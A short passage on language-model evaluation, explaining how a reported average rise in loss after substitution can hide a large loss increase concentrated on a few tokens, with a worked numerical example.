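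Substitution doesn't remove this problem for language models, because researchers usually report the average rise in loss. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that the model is slightly worse on every token. It could also mean that the loss is unchanged on 99 tokens out of 100 and rises by 10 on the other, which lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.5 to about 0.00002.
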